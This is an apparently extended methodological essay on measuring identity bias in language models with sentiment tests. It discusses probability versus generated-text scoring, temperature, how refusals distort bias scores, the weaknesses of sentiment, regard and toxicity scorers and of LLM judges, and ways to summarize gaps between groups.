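The comparison between "The gay neighbor is pleasant" and "The straight neighbor is pleasant" counts only the words they share, so the difference in frequency between "gay" and "straight" doesn't enter the sum directly. It can still affect the score indirectly, because "neighbor" may be more expected after one word than the other. Repeating the comparison with "unpleasant" and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that effect.

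Dutch CrowS-Pairs reports the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, with 50 meaning no preference. *AmchiBias* (2026) uses the same measure for identity groups in Goa, in English and Konkani, with the corrected formula of Kauf and Ivanova. But a model that processes Konkani poorly would also score about 50, so *AmchiBias* checks whether each model prefers meaningful sentences to anomalous ones. If a model scores near 50 on this check too, its neutral result on the bias test is no evidence of fairness.

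Raw pseudo-log-likelihoods are not comparable between models. BERT and RoBERTa split words differently, so their sums run over different tokens, and Salazar and colleagues warn that even a per-token average doesn't solve this. Researchers should compare models only on the differences within each pair.

### Continuing a sentence in a base model

A base model needs no instruction. The researcher gives it "The bisexual neighbor is very good at" and either reads the probabilities of the next token or samples a continuation. If the blank is in the middle of the sentence, as in "The bisexual neighbor is a ___ cook", the researcher has to fill in each candidate word and compare the probabilities of the complete sentences.

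The log probability bias score doesn't transfer directly, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) restricts it to masked models. However, *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), which tests whether models know what objects belong in which rooms, adapts it by using a neutral word where the original method has a mask. In a sentiment test, the unmarked subject can serve as the neutral version:

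$$\log \frac{P(\text{pleasant} \mid \text{The bisexual neighbor is})}{P(\text{pleasant} \mid \text{The neighbor is})}$$

The model now predicts the description from the identity term, whereas BERT predicted the identity term from the description. If all the probabilities came from one consistent distribution, this would make no difference, because Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(t \mid a)}{P(t)} = \frac{P(a \mid t)}{P(a)}$$

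But a masked model's training doesn't guarantee that its answers for different blanks are consistent, and "the neighbor" only approximates a sentence with no information about identity. The two scores are closely related, but a researcher should not treat them as the same measurement.

Next-token probabilities also miss a lot of sentiment. After "The neighbor is", a base model might continue with "a", "very" or "not", and the word that carries the sentiment comes later. A masked model doesn't have this problem when a period follows the blank, because one word has to finish the sentence. Sampling longer continuations from the base model captures the later words, but the text may drift to other people or subjects, so a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the neighbor.

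### Instructing a chat model

Sosto and colleagues added BERT's mask token to the end of every sentence and gave the same sentences to all their models. The autoregressive models also received an instruction. The researchers chose this instruction by testing four wordings at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. They checked how often the answer was the expected part of speech, such as a noun after "was hired as a".

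| Instruction | Answers with the expected part of speech |
|---|---|
| Complete the sentence by replacing the mask token with one word, without repetition or explanation | 94.04% |
| Provide only one word to replace the mask token, without repetition or explanation | 93.05% |
| Replace the mask token with one word | 90.17% |
| Complete the sentence with one word | 88.58% |

They used the wording with the highest score. Most of the improvement seems to come from forbidding repetition and explanations, since mentioning the mask token added only about 1.6 points to the simplest instruction. The test measured only grammar. "Thief" and "hero" can both be grammatical answers, so two wordings with the same score could still produce different sentiment gaps. Anyone who adopts one of these instructions should run the sentiment test with at least two of them.

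BERT and a chat model perform different tasks even when given the same mask token. BERT was trained to fill blanks marked by this token, whereas a chat model receives it as part of a written request. The chat model has to interpret the request and then write an answer, and its later training affects both steps. It may treat a sentence about a "bisexual neighbor" with an obvious gap as a sensitive question or a test. However, like BERT and unlike a base model, it can use words that come after the blank, because the instruction gives it the whole sentence before it answers.

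*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives evidence that the request matters. It compares models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the same models assigned to text. The answers reflected what the models had learned less accurately than the probabilities did, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. The paper studied linguistic knowledge rather than bias, but the implication for a sentiment test is similar. If a chat model answers "teacher" for every group, its underlying probabilities may still differ between groups.

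Researchers can check whether the scoring method affects the results by using both generated answers and probabilities with the same open-weight chat model. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assigned Llama 3.1 8B personas, such as "You are a female", and gave it multiple-choice knowledge questions. They scored either the answer the model wrote or the option with the highest log-likelihood. The average standard deviation of the accuracy scores was 0.020 with written answers and 0.013 with log-likelihoods, and the differences between personas were also smaller with log-likelihoods. The study measured accuracy, but if sentiment scores behave the same way, a study that uses probabilities for masked models and generated text for chat models will get noisier results for the chat models, even if the models are equally biased.

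### Why the likeliest word can mislead

Many tests record only the likeliest word. Suppose a model completes "The neighbor is seen as a" with "teacher" (probability 0.40, sentiment 0), "thief" (0.35, −0.5) or "hero" (0.25, +0.5). The likeliest word is "teacher", so the test records a score of 0. The expected score takes every word into account:

$$0.40 \times 0 + 0.35 \times (-0.5) + 0.25 \times 0.5 = -0.05$$

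The error can be much larger when the test compares two groups. Suppose the probabilities for "the gay neighbor" are 0.34 for "teacher", 0.36 for "thief" and 0.30 for "hero". A shift of a few points of probability has made "thief" the most likely word, so the test shows a gap of 0.5 against gay neighbors. This gap has the wrong sign, because the expected score is −0.03, slightly better than the score for the unmarked neighbor.

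Averaging over thousands of prompts reduces this problem because some of the errors cancel. But it doesn't eliminate the problem, since a model may consistently rank a negative word just above or just below a neutral one.

Sosto and colleagues checked how much their results depended on using one word per prompt by collecting five answers per prompt, on 100 prompts for each of the three kinds of subject. Average sentiment moved closer to neutral or positive with masked models, and closed models' completions for queer subjects tended to become more positive. The pattern of differences between groups generally held, but the researchers warn that using only the top answer may overstate bias.

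However, the researchers measured masked models differently from the others. They took the five most likely words from each masked model, and five samples at the default temperature from each of the other models. Likely words appear more often in samples than unlikely ones, but a plain average of the five most likely words gives a word with a probability of 0.40 the same weight as one with 0.01. In the first example above, the plain average of the three words is 0 rather than −0.05. For the autoregressive models, the temperature changed along with the number of answers, so either could have caused the difference in sentiment.

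A better method, where probabilities are available, is to choose a list $L$ of candidate words and compute the same weighted average for every model:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_{w \in L} p(w)\, s(w)}{\sum_{w \in L} p(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the sentiment score of word $w$. The denominator is the share of the model's probability that the list covers, and it belongs in the results. If the list covers 60 percent of BERT's probability but 5 percent of a chat model's, the second average describes answers that the chat model would almost never give. For a closed model that returns only text, samples at temperature 1 are the nearest equivalent.

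### How often probabilities and generated text disagree

The best direct evidence on whether the two approaches agree comes from tests of misgendering, which means using the wrong pronoun for someone. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted three existing test sets for use with both approaches. Every item states or shows a person's pronoun ("he", "she", "they" or "xe"). In the probability version, the researchers put each pronoun into a blank and checked which one made the whole text most probable. In the generation version, the model wrote five continuations of 50 tokens, and a program checked the first pronoun in each. They ran both versions on six open-weight autoregressive models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families.

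The methods disagreed on 20.2 percent of items, and on 24.2 percent of items with "xe". Agreement of about 80 percent can arise by chance when most answers are correct. If one method marks 90 percent of items correct and the other marks 88 percent, with no relation between them, they will still agree on $0.90 \times 0.88 + 0.10 \times 0.12$, or about 80 percent. The correlation between the methods was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun on one test set, but moderate to strong, between 0.40 and 0.76, on another. The researchers had built the probability version of the second set from the models' own continuations, so its sentences were ones the models were likely to write.

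Some disagreement is unavoidable, because one method looks for the likeliest pronoun and the other samples. If $p^*$ is the pronoun that the probability method selects, the chance that a sampled pronoun differs from it is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{P(p^*)}{\sum_{p} P(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all the pronouns that would fit. With 70 percent of that probability on "they", sampling will produce a different pronoun 30 percent of the time, although nothing about the model has changed. The other cause that Subramonian and colleagues identify is the text after the blank. It influences the probability method, but the model has not yet written it when it generates a pronoun.

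Both causes apply equally to sentiment tests. The 20.2 percent figure does not, because a pronoun is either right or wrong, while sentiment varies by degree. A sentiment gap is also an average over many prompts, so disagreements on single prompts can cancel out unless they all favor one group. The study also included no masked or closed models. It does show that changing the method can change the answer for the same model. Comparing BERT's probabilities with ChatGPT's replies changes both the method and the model, so a difference could come from either.

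Researchers can estimate the method's effect by running both procedures on an open-weight chat model. If the model's sentiment gap is 0.02 by probability and 0.06 by generation, a 0.04 difference in gap between a masked model and a closed one could come entirely from the method.

### Temperature and the number of samples

When a model generates text, the temperature setting controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the probability of a word becomes

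$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} p(v)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the most likely words. Temperature affects both how much the answers vary and their average sentiment. The table applies the formula to "teacher", "thief" and "hero".

| Temperature | "teacher" | "thief" | "hero" | Expected sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
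| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Published tests use many different temperatures. Sosto and colleagues used 0 for their main results, Sorokovikova and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.6, and Subramonian and colleagues kept each model's default and excluded the least likely tokens. A masked model's probabilities correspond to a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, so those are the right settings for comparing other models with a masked model. The product's default settings are better for testing what users see.

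Sampling also adds noise that a masked model's probabilities don't have. In the example, the standard deviation of the sentiment score at temperature 1 is about 0.38. With 30 samples for each of two groups, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.38^2}{30}} \approx 0.10$$

Thirty samples can be enough to detect large effects. Sorokovikova and colleagues used thirty when they asked four chat models what salary a job applicant should request, and 111 of 400 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference. But a sentiment gap of 0.03 would be too small to detect with thirty samples. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take nearly 3,000 samples per group. Spreading those samples over many templates also averages out differences in wording.

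### Refusals and evasive answers

Unlike a masked model, which always returns probabilities, a chat model may refuse to answer, and its refusal rate can depend on details unrelated to the group. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, using an interface that returns probabilities for a list of possible ratings. They asked it to rate the average intelligence of residents of 500 places from 0.0 to 9.9, giving only each place's coordinates. The model refused 10 percent of the questions. When they reversed the scale, so that 0.0 meant the highest intelligence, it refused 61 percent. Other changes in wording produced refusal rates of 0, 4 and 17 percent.

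When GPT-6 Luna did answer, it rated almost every place close to 5.0. Although the ratings differed from their mean by only 0.10 points on average, they tended to be lower where infant mortality was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.48. Wongso and colleagues could detect this pattern because they used the expected rating over all the labels. Recording only the most likely label would probably have hidden most of it.

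Their summary measure illustrates how refusals can make a model appear fairer. It multiplies the correlation $\rho$ by the average deviation of the ratings and by the square of the answer rate $\alpha$:

$$B = \rho \times \mathrm{MAD} \times \alpha^2$$

With the original wording, the rounded figures give $-0.48 \times 0.10 \times 0.90^2$, or about −0.039. With the reversed scale, they give $-0.49 \times 0.14 \times 0.39^2$, or about −0.010. The score moves most of the way to zero, and refusals account for all of this improvement, because the correlation is practically unchanged and the ratings are more spread out. The study uses ratings of places, not generated text about identity terms, but any sentiment test that combines refusals and answers in one number has the same weakness.

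In sentence completion, a word that fits anyone is the equivalent of a midpoint rating. "Person" was the most frequent completion for queer subjects in five of the ten autoregressive models that Sosto and colleagues tested, but not for unmarked or non-queer subjects in any of them. "The bisexual neighbor is a person" has neutral sentiment, so a sentiment score can't distinguish it from "The neighbor is a teacher". Subramonian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read 2,400 generated texts. Models often repeated a person's name and used no pronouns, which the automatic test counted as correct.

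What a researcher does with refusals can decide the result. Let $m$ be the average sentiment of a group's answers, $r$ the share of prompts that the model refuses, and $c$ the score that the researcher gives to a refusal. The group's average is then

$$(1 - r)\,m + r\,c$$

Suppose a chat model refuses 5 percent of prompts about group A and 40 percent of those about group B, and its answers average 0.10 for A and 0.08 for B.

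| Treatment of refusals | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Count them as neutral (0) | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Score their text, at −0.10 for "I'm sorry, but I can't" | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.082 |

The gap quadruples from the first row to the last, though the model's text is the same. The treatment of refusals can also reverse the gap. If the answers averaged −0.10 for A and −0.12 for B, dropping refusals would give group B the worse score. Counting refusals as neutral would give −0.095 for A and −0.072 for B, and group B would seem to be treated better because the model refused to discuss it more often.

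Dropping refusals also causes a problem if the model refuses mainly the prompts that would have produced negative text, because the remaining prompts about group B are then milder than those about group A. A researcher can correct for this by dropping both prompts in a counterfactual pair whenever the model refuses either, so that both averages cover matching prompts. The result applies only to prompts that the model answers for both groups.

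No single way of scoring refusals suits every purpose, so a report should give the refusal rate for each group alongside the sentiment gap among answered pairs. It should also give each group's rate of evasive answers, with "evasive" defined in advance. If a model refuses 40 percent of prompts about one group and 5 percent about another, that difference is itself a finding, and it may matter more than the tone of the answers to someone making an ordinary request.

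## Scoring the sentiment of the answers

A scorer turns each word or text in the models' answers into a number. Scorers range from short word lists to large language models, and they often give different scores to the same word. Scoring errors matter most when they are more common for one identity group than for another, because they then look like bias in the model being tested.

### Word lists with rules

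The simplest scorers look words up in a list. AFINN gives each listed word a whole number from −5 to +5 and adds up the numbers. "Kill" is −3 and "likes" is +2, so "The person likes to kill" scores −1.

VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert released in 2014 for social media posts, also has rules for context. "Very" strengthens the word after it, "not" turns a positive word negative, and capitals and exclamation marks add emphasis. VADER adds up the adjusted ratings to get a total $v$, then squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

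$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2 + 15}}$$

VADER's list rates "kill" at −3.7, so the word scores −0.69 on its own. Words not on the list add nothing to the total.

Sosto and colleagues compared four tools on the words their models generated. Besides AFINN and VADER, they tried TextBlob, which also uses a word list, and Flair, a trained classifier that labels every text positive or negative.

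| Tool | Words called negative | Words called positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0.12% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| VADER | 3.54% | 3.7% | 92.8% |
| AFINN | 4.8% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| Flair | 21.6% | 78.3% | No neutral label |

VADER rated slightly more words positive than negative, while AFINN rated more than twice as many words negative as positive. A researcher could therefore describe the same answers as balanced or mostly negative, depending on the tool. Flair's figures are high largely because it has no neutral label. It also labelled the word "homosexual" negative, while TextBlob gave "kill" a neutral score of zero.

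Sosto and colleagues chose VADER, which seems the best of the four for single words. But these percentages don't measure the tools' accuracy, which would require human ratings of the same words.

### When most answers score zero

VADER gave about 93 percent of the generated words a score of zero. QueerGen has only 100 prompts for unmarked subjects, so about seven answers determine their average score. If one of the other 93 answers changes from "teacher" to "kill", the average falls by 0.007.

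A rough calculation shows how large a gap has to be before it means much. Suppose the non-zero scores are typically about 0.45 in size, positive or negative. The standard deviation of a single score is then

$$\sqrt{0.072 \times 0.45^2} \approx 0.12$$

and the standard error of an average over 100 prompts is about 0.012. A gap of less than about 0.025 between this average and that of a much larger group could easily be chance. Three or four answers as negative as "kill" are enough to produce one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since answers to the same template tend to resemble each other.

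VADER also gives a score of 0 to both neutral words and words missing from its list. GPT-4o completed "The allosexual classmate has earned a living as a" with "prostitute". VADER scored this 0, the same as "teacher" and "writer". A classifier trained to detect negative attitudes towards people gave it a 0.99 probability of being negative. If a model answered "prostitute" for every member of one group and "teacher" for every member of another, the VADER scores would show no gap between the groups.

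Anyone using a word list should report the share of answers with a non-zero score for each group. Reading the most frequent zero-scoring words also helps. In one-word tests the same few answers recur, so a person can rate the fifty most common by hand in a few minutes.

### Regard

The classifier that flagged "prostitute" measures regard, which is the attitude a text expresses towards a group. Sheng and colleagues introduced the concept because regard can differ from sentiment. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but has positive regard for him. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

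To find out how often sentiment and regard differ, Sheng and colleagues had three people label each of 360 generated texts for both. They kept the 302 texts with a clear majority label of positive, neutral or negative. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores put the texts in the same order.

| Comparison | Openings about reputation | Openings about work |
|---|---|---|
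| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sentiment is a good substitute for regard when a text describes someone's reputation, because such texts contain many adjectives. It's a poorer substitute when the text is about someone's job, as in four of QueerGen's ten templates, because writers tend to name jobs in neutral words whatever people think of them.

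The table probably makes VADER look more accurate than it is. Sheng and colleagues used VADER to select the texts, taking three that it scored as positive and three as negative for each opening. The correlations therefore leave out texts that VADER scored as neutral, such as the one about the pimp.

Sheng and colleagues then trained a BERT model on 212 of the labelled texts to predict regard. It was right on 78 to 79 percent of the test texts, but the test set had only 30 texts, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. An average of five texts per group is also far too few to tell whether the classifier is less accurate for one of the six groups. When they applied it to GPT-2's output, it produced larger gaps in negative scores than VADER did, and they concluded that sentiment analysis may underestimate bias.

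The classifier's training texts were all about men, women, Black people, white people, gay people or straight people. Dhamala and colleagues therefore used it only for gender and race, not for religion or politics. Sosto and colleagues applied it to all thirty of their identity terms, hiding each term first. One result suggests this was risky. DeepSeek R1 completed "The genderqueer individual often behaves like a" with "androgynous", and the classifier gave this a 0.95 probability of being negative. The answer is ungrammatical and perhaps a cliché, but it is much less hostile than "prostitute".

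### How a scorer creates a false gap

Suppose a language model treats groups A and B identically, and half of the texts it writes about each are positive. The scorer recognizes 90 percent of the positive texts about A but only 80 percent of those about B. In both groups, it wrongly marks 10 percent of the remaining texts as positive. If $\pi$ is the true share of positive texts, $r$ the share of them that the scorer recognizes and $f$ its rate of false alarms, then the share it reports is

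$$q = \pi r + (1 - \pi) f$$

This gives 50 percent for group A and 45 percent for group B. The five-point gap comes entirely from the scorer. Collecting more texts only makes the false gap more statistically significant. With 2,000 texts per group, the gap would easily pass the usual significance test.

The same errors can hide a real gap. If 57 percent of the texts about group B were positive, the scorer would report

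$$0.57 \times 0.80 + 0.43 \times 0.10 \approx 0.50$$

and the two groups would seem equal. Errors that are the same for both groups do less damage, but they still shrink the gap. With $r = 0.90$ and $f = 0.10$ for everyone, a true gap of ten points appears as eight.

A researcher who knows the error rates for each group can reverse the calculation:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

For group B, this gives $(0.45 - 0.10)/(0.80 - 0.10)$, which is the correct 50 percent. Finding $r$ and $f$ is hard, and evidence from real scorers suggests that they can differ a lot between groups.

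### Toxicity classifiers and services

Toxicity scorers estimate how likely readers are to find a text rude, insulting or threatening. Bias tests often use them alongside sentiment scorers, but toxicity and negative sentiment are different. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive, and "You are so smart for a woman" is insulting even though it contains a positive word.

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment when a text names an identity group. The classifier is an open-source RoBERTa model trained on about 1.8 million public comments. Its developers had already trained it to make fewer mistakes on harmless sentences that mention identity groups.

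The researchers wrote sentences of the form "They are ___", using 100 adjectives at each of five levels from very negative to very positive. Averaging the classifier's internal representations of 50 such sentences gave a direction $v$ that stands for one level of sentiment. They then took 1,000 random tweets and checked whether moving each one slightly in that direction would raise its toxicity score. If $r_x$ is the representation of tweet $x$ and $h$ is the classifier's toxicity output, the sensitivity is the share of tweets for which it rises:

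$$\frac{\left|\{x : \nabla h(r_x) \cdot v > 0\}\right|}{1000}$$

They repeated this with 100 samples of sentences for each level. For "They are ___", the average sensitivity was 0.87 for very negative words, 0.47 for negative words and 0 for neutral and positive ones, which is how a toxicity classifier should work.

The pattern changed when the sentences named a group. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the classifier's sensitivity stayed high even for very positive words, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation tends to raise its toxicity score. For disabled people, the classifier did not respond even to very negative words. Of the seven groups tested, only sentences about women roughly followed the expected pattern for both toxicity and insults.

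These sensitivities show how often the score rises but not by how much, and they cover only one classifier and one form of sentence. Still, the direction of the errors could lead a researcher testing for bias to conclude that a model is hostile to gay people when it had praised them, and to miss real hostility towards disabled people.

#### The end of Perspective API

Many bias studies, including QueerGen, took their toxicity scores from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It is still running as of early December 2026, but a new study shouldn't depend on it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another one.

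*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. One problem it describes is that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Someone who tested one model before the update and another after it could have mistaken the effect of the update for a difference between the models.

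Perspective also misjudged identity terms. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw disclosed the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it, but did not document who labelled the training data or what instructions they had, so outsiders have never been able to trace the remaining disparities to their causes.

The replacements also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and similar open-weight models let researchers define harmful text themselves, so the results depend on how they word the definition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers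 with a fixed version.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use chat models to score the answers. They send the model the text with instructions, such as "Rate the attitude towards the neighbor from −2 to 2", and ask for a number and a short reason. The model recognizes that "prostitute" and "pimp" are unflattering, can follow irony and long texts, and needs no training data. But it may have identity biases similar to those the researcher wants to measure.

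The clearest recent evidence comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested four chat models as hate speech classifiers in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used 421 templates from HateCheck, a published test set, and filled each one with each of seven identity groups in turn.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) above 0.95. But Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or about 9 percent, compared with about 1 percent of the same statements about other groups. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for other groups, DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher and GLM's was 1.6 points higher. MiniMax's was not significantly higher.

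The models' stated reasons also differed. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Of Hy4's 30 errors, 22 followed this pattern. Stated reasons don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer, but these show that Hy4 applied different standards in its explanations.

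Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Adding detail to a rubric can therefore create a new gap without removing the old one.

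These results may not carry over to sentiment. A judge that calls "I can't stand women like you" personal dislike might still rate it as very negative. All four models tested also come from Chinese companies, while many researchers use American models as judges. But the errors closely fit the formula for false gaps, and the overall accuracy did not reveal them.

Other work gives more general reasons for caution. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, not specifically about identity, and found severe problems in most of them. *BiasScope* (2026) lists names, pronouns and stereotypes among the details that may sway a judge, but as suspicions to test rather than measured effects.

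The judge's instructions can also add bias. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge how models treat two equally qualified candidates. The prompt told the judge that candidate A belonged to a historically privileged group and candidate B to a marginalized one. The paper acknowledges that this could have primed the judge, and a second run with the order reversed showed that position also mattered. A judge scoring sentiment doesn't need to know which group is which or that the test is about bias. It should see one text at a time, in random order.

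A judge may also favor text from its own model family. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 models of different sizes to rate text by how predictable it was. The small and medium models rated text from their own fine-tuned versions above text from the largest one. This kind of preference raises every group's scores by a similar amount, so it mostly cancels out of the gap between groups within one model. It still affects comparisons of average sentiment between two models, so the judge should come from a different family than either.

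### Reducing the scorer's errors

#### Scoring only the generated word

Sosto and colleagues used VADER to score only the generated word, so that neither the identity term in the prompt nor the wording of the template would affect the score. For example, VADER rates "gossip" at −0.18 but "The neighbor likes to gossip" at +0.27, because "likes" is a positive word.

With VADER, the template affects the gap between groups even though every group gets the same one, because of the square root in VADER's formula. The difference between the scores of "kill" and an unlisted word is 0.69 when VADER scores the words alone, but 0.86 when both follow "The person likes to".

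Scoring words on their own can also mislead. "The person is very good at it" is a compliment, but "it" scores zero. The answer may also contain an identity term. RoBERTa Large's most frequent completion for queer subjects was "lesbian", and a scorer that rates that word as negative will lower the model's score. The method is also little use for longer replies, which often repeat the group's name.

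#### Replacing the identity term

For longer texts, the researcher can replace the identity term before scoring. Sosto and colleagues used "xyz" when scoring regard, and Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions with "XYZ". An ordinary adjective that seldom carries strong feelings, such as "left-handed", keeps the sentence natural, as in "the left-handed neighbor" instead of "the xyz neighbor". This may suit a trained classifier better than a string of letters that was rare in its training data.

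Replacing the identity term with a placeholder also directly tests the scorer, because the average difference between its scores with and without the term is the term's effect. The researcher can calculate this effect for each group, using both placeholders to check that the result doesn't depend on which one is used.

Dhamala and colleagues warn that hiding the term leaves other clues to the group. A text that mentions a mosque, a wife or a Pride march may still reveal it. The scorer may also be less accurate on one group's texts for reasons unrelated to the term, such as dialect or a different mix of occupations.

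Sometimes the identity term is also what makes a text offensive. Replacing "woman" with "left-handed person" in "You are so smart for a woman" makes the sentence odd but no longer sexist. Scoring each text with and without the term at least shows which results depend on it.

#### Using several scorers

If VADER, a regard classifier and a judge all find a gap in the same direction, the gap is less likely to come from an error in one of them. But scorers can share errors, and three that share the same mistake are no better than one. Two sentiment tools both failed on the pimp example, and Detoxify and Perspective were trained on related data. Combining scorers of different types is therefore more useful than adding another word list.

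As with templates, researchers should choose the main scorer before the test and report the results from every scorer they use. When scorers disagree, reading a few dozen of the disputed texts usually shows why.

Before using any scorer, it makes sense to test it on sentences where the right answer is known, such as those in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses a language model to write more varied sentence pairs for this purpose, much as Kocielnik and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Such pairs show whether the scorer treats identity terms differently, but not whether its accuracy differs on the texts that the tested model writes.

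#### Checking against human labels

Estimating the error rates $r$ and $f$ requires human labels for a sample of the actual answers that includes every group. Dhamala and colleagues checked their sentiment scores against labels for 1,960 texts, but all of those texts came from the gender prompts, so the check doesn't show that VADER was equally accurate for texts about Islam and Christianity.

A researcher also needs about 200 truly positive texts per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between recognition rates of 90 and 80 percent. Finding that many by labelling answers at random could take more than 5,000 answers per group if only about 4 percent are positive, as VADER's figures suggest for QueerGen. It takes less work to label all the answers that the scorer marks as positive or negative, plus a random sample of those it scores as zero. The researcher then has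 to weight each labelled zero by the number of zeros it represents, or the scorer will seem to miss far fewer texts than it does.

Hiding the group from annotators prevents their prejudices from affecting the labels, but it also prevents them from noticing a remark that is insulting only to that group. One solution is to have two sets of annotators label the same texts, one with the group term visible and the other with it hidden.

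Annotators also disagree with each other, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that their labels differ systematically between demographic groups, so a scorer that matches the average label may not match the judgment of any group. If gay annotators find a joke about gay neighbors hostile and straight annotators find it friendly, a majority vote among mostly straight annotators will label it friendly. A researcher can calculate the sentiment gap separately from each group's labels. If the gap appears with one group's labels but not another's, the report should give both figures, since an average would hide the disagreement.

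## Turning sentiment scores into a measure of bias

Scoring produces a list of numbers for each identity group, and the researcher must choose how to measure the difference between the lists. Suppose four texts about group A score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four texts about group B score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

The simplest measure is the difference in means, $\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$. Both groups average 0.5, so the difference is zero, even though the texts about group B have extreme scores and half of them are more negative than any text about group A.

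The odds ratio compares how often texts count as positive. The researcher picks a cut-off $\tau$ and finds the share of texts above it, $p_A$ and $p_B$. Then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, half of the texts in each group are positive and the odds ratio is 1. A cut-off of 0.3 gives a ratio of 3, in favor of group A, and 0.7 gives one third, in favor of group B. The odds ratio also doesn't show how common positive texts are. It is 2 when 2 percent of one group's texts and 1 percent of the other's are positive, and also when the shares are 57 and 40 percent.

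The Wasserstein-1 distance removes the need for a cut-off. It is the difference between the shares of positive texts, averaged over every possible cut-off from 0 to 1:

$$W_1(A,B) = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau) \right| d\tau$$

When the two groups have equal numbers of texts, we can compute the distance more easily by sorting both lists of scores, pairing the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and averaging the absolute differences. In the example, the differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.2.

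However, the distance has no direction. It would also be 0.2 if every text about group B scored 0.2 lower or 0.2 higher than its counterpart, so it makes sense to report the signed difference in means as well. If the two are equal in size, one group scores at least as high as the other at every rank. If the distance is much larger, as here, the groups differ mainly in how spread out their scores are.

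### Summarizing many groups

With seven religions there are 21 pairs, so researchers often reduce the group averages $\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_K$ to one number. Two common choices are the range and the mean absolute deviation:

$$\mathrm{Range} = \max_k \bar{s}_k - \min_k \bar{s}_k \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\bar{s}_k - \bar{s}\right|$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the group averages. The range depends on only two groups and ignores the rest. The mean absolute deviation uses them all but can make a problem for one group look minor. If four groups average 0.5 and a fifth averages 0.3, it is only 0.064. Neither number identifies the group with the low score, so a report should list the group averages too.

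Both measures also tend to be too high. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) made this argument in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* about measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between groups, and it applies equally to sentiment. Random error moves some group averages up and others down, which spreads them out even if the model treats every group the same. Suppose the true averages are identical and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The expected range is then about 0.12 with five groups and 0.15 with nine. A researcher comparing nine social classes with five political groups could easily mistake this difference for greater bias about class.

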